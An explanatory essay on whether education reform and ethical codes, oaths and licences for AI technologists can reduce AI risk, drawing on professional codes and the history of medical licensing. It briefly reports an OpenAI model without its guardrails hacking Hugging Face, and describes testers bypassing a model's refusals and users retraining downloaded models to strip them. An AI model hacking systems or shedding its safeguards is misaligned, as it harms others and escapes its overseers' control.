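# Education Reform and Ethical Rules for Technologists as Protection Against AI Risk

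## What is being proposed, and how could it reduce AI risk?

Academics and campaigners have proposed education reform and ethical rules for technologists to make society safer as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. Education reform would teach the public to use AI systems and judge their output, and would teach ethics and safety to the people who build those systems. Ethical rules would put duties on technologists, meaning the engineers, researchers and developers who design, train, test or deploy AI systems. These rules range from a voluntary promise to a licence that a board can take away. Rules that bind technologists do not automatically bind the organisations that employ them, and school courses reach neither group.

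Some proposals combine education reform with ethical rules. In *Existential Literacy*, a collection of essays by Ueno, Rutledge and colleagues, the Japanese AI researcher Haruki Ueno calls for ethical standards, backed by law, for AI researchers and their employers. He also wants schools to teach AI literacy (the knowledge and skill people need to use AI systems and judge their output and effects) from the middle grades on. Other proposals focus on the people who build AI. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. In *Moral compass*, the children's rights campaigner Kailash Satyarthi would instead educate AI engineers by sending them out of their laboratories for a month to meet children who work in mines and families displaced by conflict.

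### AI risk and societal resilience

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI through misuse, malfunction, loss of human control or wider social effects. Misuse is well documented. Criminals already use AI to produce scams, blackmail material and fake intimate images, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. Malfunctions are errors by AI systems, and the resulting harms Sharma lists include the arrest of innocent people. There is now a case of loss of control as well. An OpenAI model running without its usual safety guardrails hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. Wider social effects arise when many people use AI in ordinary ways. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of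 falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, such as writing.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face case does not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025. The hack came to light less than a year later, so the judgement already looks dated.

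The same authors define societal resilience as how well a society's systems can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. If attackers use AI to target a hospital's computers, for example, requiring a second proof of identity at log-in helps the hospital resist the attack. If staff can disconnect infected machines from the network, the hospital absorbs the shock and keeps treating patients. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the attack to the authorities helps other hospitals adapt. Education falls mostly under resistance, through courses in media literacy (the skill of judging where information comes from and whether to trust it) and programmes that make the public aware of AI risks.

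Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is not. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context. They write only that education may be relevant, and that its value depends on the harm in question, how it comes about and the community concerned. This is weak support for a measure that so many people recommend. Funding is also small. OpenAI has committed $50 million to a group of causes that includes AI literacy, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

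*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) assesses a country's resilience in three categories. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity means the resources for responding right after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity means longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe. AI literacy falls in this third category, as one possible indicator for cyber risk.

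When they applied the framework to Australia, they found gaps in medical stockpiles and in the cybersecurity workforce. They could not tell whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough" and much of their data consisted of international rankings. They left out loss of control because there were no definitions that would let them assess it. The framework treats AI literacy as good for a country but includes no estimate of how much harm AI literacy prevents.

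In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) applied the same framework to companies and tried it on 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft's disclosed practices were strong where safety and product strategy coincide, as in testing what AI agents can do. They were weaker where a commitment would conflict with commercial interests, as with fixed red lines, emergency shutdown, and redress for people harmed by an agent. None of the paper's sixteen indicators covers the ethical duties or training of individual technologists.

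Simons and colleagues also raise the objection that the word "resilience" can make the technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people affected, who must then adjust. Public education is open to the same objection, since it leaves the recipient of a fraudulent message to do work that the builder of the AI model might have made unnecessary.

### Five steps from a new system to its harm

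Dividing the path to harm into steps helps show where each proposal would act. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses five steps and illustrates them with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person. The table's right-hand column gives the paper's examples of measures that could interrupt the path at each step. The measures in the last three rows are for phishing.

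| Step | What happens in the spear-phishing case | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | Building the model so that it refuses harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available, and a cybercriminal is among its users | Releasing it in stages, or cutting off customers who break the terms |
| Use | The criminal automates the writing of phishing messages to a company's staff | Making staff names and contact details harder to find |
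| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal gets into the company's sensitive files | Training staff to spot phishing; limiting who can open the files |
| Impact | The company makes arms; the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state, and people die as a result | Planting false documents among the real ones |

Measures at the first two steps, called *capability-modifying interventions*, change which AI systems exist or who can get them. Measures at the last three, called *adaptation interventions*, reduce the resulting harm without changing the systems or their spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance (reducing harmful use), defence (reducing the initial harm from a given use) and remedy (reducing the impact of a given initial harm).

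Ethical rules for technologists belong to the capability-modifying group. An engineer who takes such a rule seriously can decline to build a capability, insist on a test, or argue for a slower release. These steps come before any criminal has the model, which is what Sharma means by addressing harms "at their inception". A rule that obliges technologists to report dangers would also reduce some of the risk after a system is in use, since Bernardi and colleagues list protection for whistleblowers as a defence against loss of control.

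Public education is a form of adaptation. Anti-phishing training, as in the example above, is a defence, and so are the public awareness campaigns that Bernardi and colleagues suggest against AI-made election propaganda. Education can plausibly also help before and after the point where defences act. "Use" in their scheme includes accidents, and an office worker who knows that chatbots invent facts may check a reference before relying on it. At the impact step, an employee who realises within the hour that a message has fooled her can raise the alarm before the thief finds a buyer.

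Teaching technologists is a form of education, but it supports the first route because its purpose is to change what they build. Sharma traces AI harms to engineers who lack the knowledge to make better systems or who have orders not to make them. A course can help engineers who lack the knowledge, but it does much less for those under orders, for whom a binding rule might matter.

Both approaches have limits. Ethical rules affect only the technologists they bind, and the number of technologists keeps growing. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If one engineer refuses to do the work, another may agree to do it. Education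 can reach everyone, but it starts to help only when the dangerous system is already in circulation.

### Why people propose the two together

The best argument for combining ethical rules with education is that the rules could delay the spread of new AI capabilities, and education could help people prepare in the meantime. The first developer to reach a given capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost of copying it then falls fast. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she supports modest delays in spreading new capabilities because they give society more time to build defences. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason. One of Toner's suggestions for using the time is a large programme to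 educate the operators of critical infrastructure about coming AI-driven cyberattacks.

People disagree about how much time society has to prepare. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the most capable systems are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, and conclude that resilience should come first. A few months is enough for a crash course at a power company but far too short for a new school curriculum, so general AI literacy can help only if schools have built it up before a particular danger appears. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have been slow to invest in resilience because it requires many agencies and local bodies to act together, whereas a restriction on AI companies requires one decision and puts the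 burden on the firms that create the risk.

The argument applies less well to loss of control. Toner limits her case to misuse, where societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people. If she is right, public education would do little to reduce the risk of losing control, and reducing it would depend more on what technologists and their employers do at the first two steps.

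Supporters of the two measures also disagree with each other. The media psychologist Pamela Rutledge, a contributor to the Ueno and colleagues collection, complains that restricting technology has become a substitute for education. But most of the 386 experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) thought institutions have to act first, because individuals cannot cope with AI just by adapting on their own. Many of these experts still wanted more AI literacy. They gave opinions about what would help and did not test them.

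### Five strengths of ethical rule

"Ethical rules" can mean anything from a statement on a web page to a criminal law. If a manager tells a technologist to skip a safety test and release a model, the consequences of complying depend on the kind of rule in force.

1. **Advice.** An employer, conference or professional body has published principles that recommend testing. Nothing happens to her.
2. **Professional oath.** She has promised, usually in public, to follow stated duties at work. She has broken her word, which may cost her some sleep and some reputation.
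3. **Code of ethics with discipline.** A professional body has set out her duties in writing and can reprimand or expel her. She can go on doing the same job without being a member.
4. **Licence.** The law reserves the work for people whom a board has admitted. If the board expels her, she can no longer do it.
5. **Statutory duty.** A law requires the test. A regulator or court can punish her whether or not she belongs to any profession, and the legislature can put the same duty on her employer.

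The fourth rung changes the manager's position as well as hers. If she refuses, he has to find another licence-holder, who would risk the same penalty. This is how Sharma expects licensing to move control over design from companies to engineers. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, likewise presents the idea as a way for developers to resist profit pressure. Their terms vary, though. Sharma uses "oath" in the title but proposes a licence, while Gosier writes of an ethics code. Ueno's demand for legal enforcement against both researchers and employers is closest to the fifth rung.

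The list is ordered by what can happen to a person who breaks each rule, not by how well the rules work. An unenforced statute may affect behavior less than an oath that colleagues take seriously. The list leaves out ethics review, in which a committee can require changes to a project or stop it, because such reviews judge projects rather than people.

### Four levels of evidence

Studies of rules and of education measure very different things, and the same rule or course can succeed on one measure and fail on another. The results fall into four levels, from weakest to strongest. The examples below are invented.

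| Level | An ethics code for technologists | An anti-phishing course for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | Engineers rate safety as more important than before | Staff say that phishing worries them more |
| Changed stated choices | Given a written scenario, more engineers say they would refuse to release an untested model | Shown a sample message, more staff say they would not click |
| Changed observed behaviour | Company records show fewer releases without tests | Fewer staff click on a fake phishing message that the employer sends as a check |
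| Less harm | Fewer people suffer harm from the company's models | Criminals steal less from the company |

Teaching people to value safety may not change what they do or reduce total harm. An engineer who values safety may still misjudge what it requires, and one who says on a questionnaire that she would refuse unethical work may not refuse when her manager is pressing her and she could lose her job. Even if behaviour does change, total harm may not fall, because a rival could release a model that her company held back, or a phishing gang could move on to a firm with untrained staff.

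Bernardi and colleagues suggest judging adaptation measures with controlled trials and natural experiments (comparisons that arise without researchers arranging them). They also warn that AI's role in causing a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than smoking's, which makes results at the fourth level the hardest to get.

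## What ethical rules apply to people who build AI today?

Anyone can train an AI model and release it to the public without first accepting a code of ethics. The main codes for computing come from professional societies, which can discipline only their own members and cannot stop them from working. Oaths for AI engineers are still mostly proposals. Ethics committees review some university research on AI before it receives funding, but a company that pays for its own research does not need their approval.

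### The codes and whom they bind

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society for people who work in computing, rewrote its code of ethics after 26 years because computers now run pacemakers and help decide whom to hire. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a much shorter code that asks members to help the public understand new technologies, including "intelligent systems". In Britain, the code of BCS (2022), the Chartered Institute for IT, applies to every member, whatever their job and wherever they work. The newest code comes from ISC2, an organisation for cybersecurity professionals, which published it in February 2026 after consulting almost 1,400 of them, according to IT Brew's *ISC2 debuts code of conduct for cybersecurity profession*.

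| Code | Whom it covers | What to do about a danger | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | ACM members | Report signs of risk, and consider blowing the whistle if leaders do not act | Expulsion from ACM |
| IEEE | IEEE members | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | Expulsion from IEEE |
| BCS | BCS members | Warn the employer or client of the likely risks when their instructions conflict with professional judgement | Expulsion from BCS |
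| ISC2 | Cybersecurity professionals in general | Report security flaws, bad practice and unethical behaviour | None at launch |

The ACM and BCS codes differ sharply on confidentiality. The ACM code lets members disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to the appropriate authorities. The BCS code allows disclosure only if the member's employer agrees or legislation requires it. Suppose a member finds that her company has published a safety claim that its own tests contradict. Under the ACM code, she could take the test results to a regulator. The BCS code requires her to warn her employer, but if the employer does nothing, she may not take the results elsewhere unless a law obliges her to.

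A technologist who belongs to both BCS and another professional society must follow the stricter rule, because BCS does not let members use another body's code to weaken its own. Yet BCS also tells members to support a colleague who blows the whistle in good faith. It is hard to see how a member could follow both instructions if the whistleblower's evidence is confidential.

None of the four codes binds the company. BCS states that its code covers the individual's conduct, not the employer's business or ethics. ACM comes closer with its principles for leaders, under which a manager should not set up processes that tend to enable violations of the code. A manager who orders his team to skip a safety test would probably breach that principle, but he would do so as an individual, and ACM can act against him only if he is a member.

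### Penalties in practice

Under the procedure ACM used in 2022, a complaint goes to the chair of its ethics committee, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair can drop the complaint, offer the member a way to put things right, or have it investigated. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. If the member disputes the finding, the case can go to ACM's governing council, where three-quarters of all members must agree that a violation more likely than not took place. A member who loses can appeal, and ACM now has a separate committee for appeals.

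Two features of this procedure would hinder a complaint about an AI model. Harm from a model may take longer than 180 days to come to light, and the chair then decides whether to hear the complaint. ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter or if legal action is already under way. A dispute about a company's product will often meet one of those conditions.

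ACM receives few complaints under its code of ethics. According to its magazine, Communications of the ACM, there were between 5 and 10 a year from 2018 to early 2023, and only 2 to 5 of those were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year under its publication rules, which cover offences such as plagiarism, and about 35 of those were actionable. The low number of complaints under the code may mean that members behave well, but it seems at least as likely that engineers who are worried about a product do not think of taking their concerns to ACM.

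ACM also keeps most of its findings confidential, which limits the damage to an offender's reputation. In 2023 it consulted members on a draft policy that would have let it inform an offender's employer in more serious cases. A law firm that reviewed the draft warned ACM of a significant risk of defamation claims.

IEEE has a similar process. A hearing board examines the complaint, and under the bylaws in IEEE (2022), its findings stand only if two-thirds of the directors present uphold them. The directors can reduce the penalty the hearing board recommends but cannot increase it. They may also announce the result to the whole membership. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023), for example, reported that a senior member had been suspended for five years for breaking the clause on harassment.

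IEEE's code requires engineers to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, but IEEE offers limited help when the danger comes from an engineer's employer. Its reporting line accepts only reports about IEEE's own business and activities, such as conference finances, elections and plagiarism. IEEE tells members with concerns about an employer to find their own adviser or speak to the employer. Under its bylaws, an engineer whose livelihood is at risk because she followed the code can ask IEEE for support. The directors may then publish an opinion in her favour or back her in court on the point of principle, but they are not obliged to do either.

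BCS members must report any breach by another member as soon as they learn of it, which is more than ACM asks. Even so, discipline can be slow, as the Post Office scandal showed. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran British post offices were wrongly prosecuted after faulty software, Horizon, made money appear to be missing from their accounts (BCS, 2025). In 2024, nine years after the last of those prosecutions, BCS promised that once the public inquiry had finished, it would withdraw chartered status, its mark of professional standing, from any member found in breach of the code.

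BCS considers this kind of discipline too weak. UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* describes the organisation's 2024 election manifesto, which called for people in AI and other high-stakes technical jobs to be publicly registered and held to account like doctors. The current BCS register lists only members who have chosen to appear on it. In 2025 BCS asked more specifically for registration to be a condition of every public-sector technology job, including those of contractors, and for a public register for high-impact work such as automated decision-making.

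*Public want higher professional standards for government IT staff* (Markson, 2025) reported a poll of 2,202 adults that accompanied the 2025 proposals. 82% agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should register and meet independent standards, but only half thought that an independent body such as BCS should uphold those standards. The results need some caution because BCS paid for the poll and would be an obvious candidate to run the scheme. The poll also measured only what the public wants, not whether registration would make any system safer.

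ISC2's code had no enforcement mechanism at its launch. Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, told IT Brew that members would debate how to hold themselves accountable. The code includes a responsibility to secure new technologies such as AI, but it is only advisory until members agree on how to enforce it.

### Oaths, from Popper to the Oxford AI Oath

People have been proposing oaths for scientists for more than half a century. In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested to a congress in Vienna that science students should take an oath like the Hippocratic one. They would promise to advance knowledge and respect their teachers, but their loyalty to humanity would come first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat took up the idea in his Nobel Peace Prize speech in 1995. He later backed a text written by a student group, in which graduates promise not to use their education "for any purpose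 intended to harm human beings or the environment". Both men were thinking mainly of the atomic bomb.

In 2001, the biologist John Sulston hoped that a public promise to be truthful would protect scientists from employers who wanted them to be less truthful. In theory, a scientist under pressure could point to the promise and say she was not free to comply.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) counted sixteen oaths proposed for scientists or engineers during the 20th century, most of them after 1970. The number of attempts suggests that none caught on. At an AAAS meeting in 2000, critics doubted that scientists would ever agree on a text, and thought an oath might improve scientists' image without changing their conduct. They also objected that people could use an oath to shut down legitimate research, such as work on stem cells. Participants were willing to tolerate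 people who wrote oaths, but concluded that an oath carried serious risks for science.

The newer oaths for AI engineers could hinder research. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Dana Suskind, a surgeon, presents her text as a starting point for people who know the field better. Engineers who take the oath promise not to build systems "designed to deceive, manipulate, or misrepresent reality". Read literally, this promise forbids a safety researcher from deliberately training a small model to lie in order to find out whether a new test can catch it.

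Another clause rules out tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. It directly addresses the worry about loss of control, and it is more concrete than anything in the older oaths. It also seems to forbid companies from publishing models for download, since nobody can recall the copies. Some people would welcome that result and others would call it a disaster for open research, so an engineer who recites the clause at graduation may be taking a side in that dispute without realising it.

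If an oath has no penalties, a researcher can interpret such clauses sensibly and keep working. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) would add penalties. Those who take it promise to support only researchers who follow it, and to insist on removing the others from scientific posts, "in extreme cases from all positions". Gams writes that scientists should defend factual truths and exclude colleagues who persistently deny them, and his examples include disputed questions about sex and gender. Enforced this way, the oath tests a researcher's opinions as well as her conduct, and whoever interprets it decides which opinions are acceptable. The critics at the AAAS meeting had feared something like this.

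The Oxford AI Oath is more cautious. Lyndon Drake, a priest and AI researcher, explains in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026) that people in industry had approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance. The group behind the oath has published an open letter that anyone can sign, but in June 2026 it still planned to spend some months on the oath itself before forming a fellowship of people who have taken it. Drake wants to reach the great majority of AI workers, who run neither companies nor governments but still make moral decisions in their daily work. A promise about daily work suits these people, but they may have little say over what their companies release.

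AI workers disagree about whether an oath would help. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, quotes the technology adviser John Nosta, who thought an oath would be more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution, and the computer scientist Daniel Roy, who found the comparison with medicine too weak to be useful. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist then visiting Google, supported the idea because AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects. The same facts make an oath harder to uphold, because people harmed by an AI system will rarely know who built it, while a patient can complain about a doctor by name.

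An oath without a penalty depends on what colleagues think of a person who breaks it. In the interview published as Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich said he thought this pressure was weak in AI. He compared the field with gene editing, where researchers had agreed to a moratorium on editing human embryos. When one scientist went ahead anyway, others shut him out of their meetings, journals refused his papers, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich said that when he asked people to name an AI scientist whom the field had cast out over a model, almost nobody could.

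### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Ethics review requires researchers to get a committee's approval for a project, so that ethical conduct does not depend only on their promises. In medicine and psychology, institutional review boards oversee research on human subjects. According to Reich, AI researchers typically do not need approval from such a board. He gives the example of a researcher who collects photographs of faces from the internet and trains a model to predict who will commit crimes. A review board might have refused permission, but the researcher is not required to ask for it.

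Stanford's institute for human-centred AI tried to close this gap with a pilot scheme called the Ethics and Society Review. Any project that applies to the institute for a grant must go through the review, and the panel includes people from anthropology, history, medicine and philosophy. The review is harder to ignore than a code of ethics because researchers who skip it cannot keep their grant. It does not apply to companies that use their own funds, so it leaves out most of the people who build the largest models.

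A committee can also miss the danger in a project it has approved. ACM's booklet on its code of ethics describes a fictional medical researcher, Quinn, who builds a tool to link genetic test results, diagnoses and social media posts. The ethics board approves the study because all the data are anonymous or public. Quinn later suggests publishing the tool's source code so that others can check it for bugs. But others could also use the code to identify the patients, so publishing it could amount to publishing the linked data. ACM warns that the board's members may not have the technical knowledge to recognize this risk.

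The problem is worse for a panel that reviews grant applications for AI research, because it has only a plan to judge, and nobody may know what the model can do until someone has trained it. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models have proposed a board that would act later, by setting norms for the release of large models. This board would have a trained model to examine, but by then the company has already spent its money and wants a return.

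### Applying one clause to a model release

The decision to release a model is a good test of whether an ethical code can guide anyone. Under the ACM code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use, or it should not be deployed".

A company might finish a general-purpose model that refuses most requests for help with cyberattacks, but testers keep finding new ways around the refusals. The team then asks one of its engineers, an ACM member, whether the model is ready.

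She first has to decide whether the clause applies. It does, because the testers are still finding new risks and have no reason to think they have found them all. So the company must either keep reassessing the model or not release it.

If the company plans to run the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, repeat the tests and withdraw the model if the results are bad, so she can make her approval conditional on those steps. She should ask who will carry them out, how often, and whether that person has the authority to switch the model off. If the company plans to move the whole team to the next model the day after launch, the clause gives her a clear reason to object.

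The answer is less clear if the company plans to publish the model for download. Users can retrain their copies to remove the refusals, and the company will not see them do it. The company can keep testing the original, but the systems evolving in use will be the users' copies. On this reading, she should advise against release.

A colleague who is also an ACM member could disagree in good faith. He could point out that the clause requires reassessment but does not mention recall, and that outside researchers may well test a public model more thoroughly than the company would. Under the same code, which describes open-source software favorably, members should also consider whether their work will be broadly accessible. She could cite another clause, under which not building a system may be the best option if misuse is predictable. The code puts the public good first but does not otherwise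 rank these principles, so it does not settle a disagreement in which both members believe they are serving the public good.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that all such codes list values but leave open what to do when those values conflict, so engineers pick the principle that suits them, rely on gut feeling or stop paying attention. They cite a survey of 84 AI ethics documents in which 73 mention transparency and only 6 mention solidarity. Broad agreement on a value does not help much, because organisations that share it still draw very different recommendations from it.

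Their paper also describes a problem that better wording would not solve. By the time a development team starts on a robot to care for elderly people, managers have already decided to build it and how to make money from it. The engineers can still make sure the robot stores no video of its patients, but they have little say over whether it should exist. Managers usually also decide whether to release a model. The engineer in the example was asked for advice, and her company can release the model even if she advises against it.

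ACM answers the charge of abstraction in the code's preamble, which states that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and is meant as a basis for making decisions. The example partly supports this reply. The clause ruled out releasing the model and forgetting about it, and it led the engineer to ask who could switch the model off, though it did not settle the question of downloads. The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to deliberate about ethics as they work, and ACM's booklet teaches a similar routine for working out who is affected, which principles apply and what the options are.

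Deliberation can still lead to surprising conclusions. In another of ACM's invented cases, a security team writes a destructive program to wipe out a web host that shelters criminals. ACM concludes that this is consistent with the code, provided the team takes precautions to protect the host's honest customers. Other readers could follow the same process and decide that the team should not have attacked. In a similar real case in 2008, the host's internet provider cut off its connection instead.

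Leaving so much to judgement makes a code difficult to enforce. If a criminal used the downloaded model in an attack, ACM's council would have to decide whether the colleague who favoured release had broken the code, and he would have a reasonable defence. ACM's publications board can judge plagiarism more easily because it can compare two texts. This may partly explain why ACM handles so many more cases about publications. A stricter clause could forbid anyone to publish a model until it had passed a named test. ACM could enforce that clause much more easily, but the test would probably go out of date before ACM revised the code, since few tests of AI models stay useful for even two years and ACM took 26 years to replace its last code.

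## How did medicine make its ethics binding?

A doctor who seriously breaks her profession's rules can lose the legal right to practise, a heavier penalty than ACM or BCS can impose on any member. The Hippocratic Oath, which people who want an oath for AI engineers usually have in mind, did little to make medicine's rules binding. They bind because legislatures, licensing boards, courts and research funders attached penalties to them, mostly during the 20th century and often after doctors had done serious harm.

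### What each part adds

The oath is the oldest and weakest part of medical ethics. The Greek original, the Hippocratic oath, dates from between the fifth and third centuries BC. A new doctor swore by Apollo and other gods to treat his teacher's sons as brothers, keep patients' secrets, give nobody poison and leave surgery to others. The phrase "first do no harm" does not appear in it. In 1948 the World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted a modern replacement, the Declaration of Geneva, in response to the medical crimes of the Second World War. Doctors who take it now promise not to use their knowledge to violate human rights, "even under threat".

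By 2018 every graduate of a US medical school made some kind of public promise. None used the original Hippocratic oath, and the wording varied widely between schools. Breaking such a promise carries no penalty of its own. Only an experiment could show whether saying it aloud changes what a doctor does.

Training, licensing and discipline each play a different role. Suppose a surgeon operates while drunk and injures a patient. Her teachers had several years during her training to notice a drinking problem and fail her. Her licence gives the state medical board power over whether she can practise, and the board can discipline her by reprimanding her, suspending her or revoking the licence.

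None of this compensates the patient, who has to sue for malpractice. He must show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a competent surgeon and that this caused his injury. If he wins, the hospital that employs her may also have to pay, which gives it a reason to stop drunk surgeons from operating.

Research review takes place before anyone has been harmed. A surgeon who wants to test a new operation must first persuade a committee that the risk is reasonable and that the patients will know what they are agreeing to.

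### Flexner and the closing of the schools

By 1900 most American states required doctors to hold a licence, but the training behind it was often poor. Many medical schools were small businesses owned by local doctors, who taught part-time and lived off the students' fees. A student could typically get a degree after two years without dissecting a body. In 1908 the American Medical Association (AMA), which wanted to get rid of the worst schools, asked the Carnegie Foundation to survey every medical school. The foundation chose Abraham Flexner, who had run a private school and had no medical training. He visited all 155 schools in the United States and Canada.

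In *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, Flexner (1910) demanded at least two years of college before medical school, which only 16 of the schools required, followed by four years of training split evenly between the sciences and a teaching hospital. He wanted most schools to close and the rest to join universities and hire full-time teachers. According to Schmick (2022), in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*, he would have kept only 28 in the United States.

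The country had 160 medical schools in 1904, 85 in 1920 and 66 in 1935. Schmick puts the fall at 40% between 1905 and 1915, a period that begins five years before Flexner's report came out, so the report was not solely responsible.

A harsh report alone would probably not have closed so many schools. The AMA rated the schools, and University of Houston's *The Flexner Report* explains that the Federation of State Medical Boards, founded in 1912, accepted those ratings as authoritative. A student at a badly rated school therefore risked earning a degree that would not get him a licence. Schools were also more likely to fail in states whose licensing rules required longer training. Licensing boards backed the new teaching standards, whereas no course in AI ethics has similar backing.

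The closures seem to have saved lives. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared US counties between 1900 and 1930 by how close they were to schools that closed, how many doctors those schools had produced, and when the schools closed. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%, but infant mortality fell by 8% and mortality among everyone else by 4%. Clay and colleagues suggest that losing poorly trained doctors may have been good for patients.

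Flexner's reforms are evidence about competence, since they concerned laboratories and hospital teaching. LeBlanc (2007) points out in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records* that most medical schools did not mention professionalism in their curricula until the last few decades.

Black students bore much of the harm. Flexner recommended keeping only two of the seven Black medical schools, Howard and Meharry, and the other five had all closed by 1923. He expected Black doctors to treat only Black patients. Washington University School of Medicine's *1910* quotes part of his argument for training them, which was that infections spread from Black people to their white neighbours. *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012) traces the idea of a limited role for Black doctors to the Black schools themselves.

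Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated how many doctors the five schools could have trained if they had stayed open. They assumed that each school's graduating class would have grown by about one student a year, up to 100, as classes did at the schools that stayed open. On that basis, the five would have produced between 27,773 and 35,315 more graduates by 2019.

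The assumptions are generous, since the five schools had produced only about 800 graduates in total and one closed in the year of the report. If only the two schools still open in 1912 had survived, the estimate falls to between 10,587 and 13,403. That is still a large loss in a country where fewer than 8% of doctors were Black in 2019.

Flexner was not the only cause here either. Campbell and colleagues note that enrolment at Black medical schools began to fall as early as 1906, after the Association of American Medical Colleges started requiring a four-year high school diploma. The rule did not mention race, but segregation kept many Black students from earning the diploma. Women made up more than 10% of doctors in some cities by 1900, but their share of the profession then fell too, according to *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019).

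### Midwives, licences and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence that a licence can reduce harm comes from midwives. In 1900 they attended about half of American births, mostly at home, and in most states anyone could call herself a midwife. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied 22 states that began to require a licence between 1900 and 1940. It compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced licensing with the change over the same years in states that had not. It also allowed for differences in population, other health laws, and water and milk quality.

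Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended around 40% of births before the First World War. If the whole reduction came from those births, maternal deaths in them fell by about 18%.

States that licensed midwives might have been improving public health in other ways at the same time. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked at deaths that midwives could hardly have influenced, such as those from influenza, tetanus and infections unrelated to childbirth. These did not fall significantly after licensing. Nor had maternal deaths begun to fall before it. The breakdown of the deaths also makes sense:

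| Maternal deaths | Estimated fall after licensing |
|---|---|
| From childbed fever, an infection that attendants often spread | 8% |
| From other causes | 7% |
| In towns of more than 10,000 people, where enforcement was stricter | 9% |
| In smaller places | 4%, which could be chance |

Even the least strict midwife licensing laws reduced deaths by about 5%. In eight of the 18 states with records from before and after the law, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Mississippi had no exam, and officials judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. Laws that required a midwife to graduate from a midwifery school may have reduced deaths more, but the difference could be due to chance.

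Most of this again seems to reflect competence, since midwives learned to keep clean, leave forceps alone and recognise when a birth was going wrong. But many of the laws also required evidence of good moral character. Licensing may have discouraged some midwives from performing abortions, and the records did not list abortion deaths separately until 1930. The study measures the combined effect of the laws' requirements, so we can't tell from it whether the character tests saved any lives.

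Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors came to births from the bedsides of infectious patients and used forceps too freely. They also competed with midwives for work. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* calls this the classic conflict of interest in a profession, whose members want both to serve the public and to make money from what they know.

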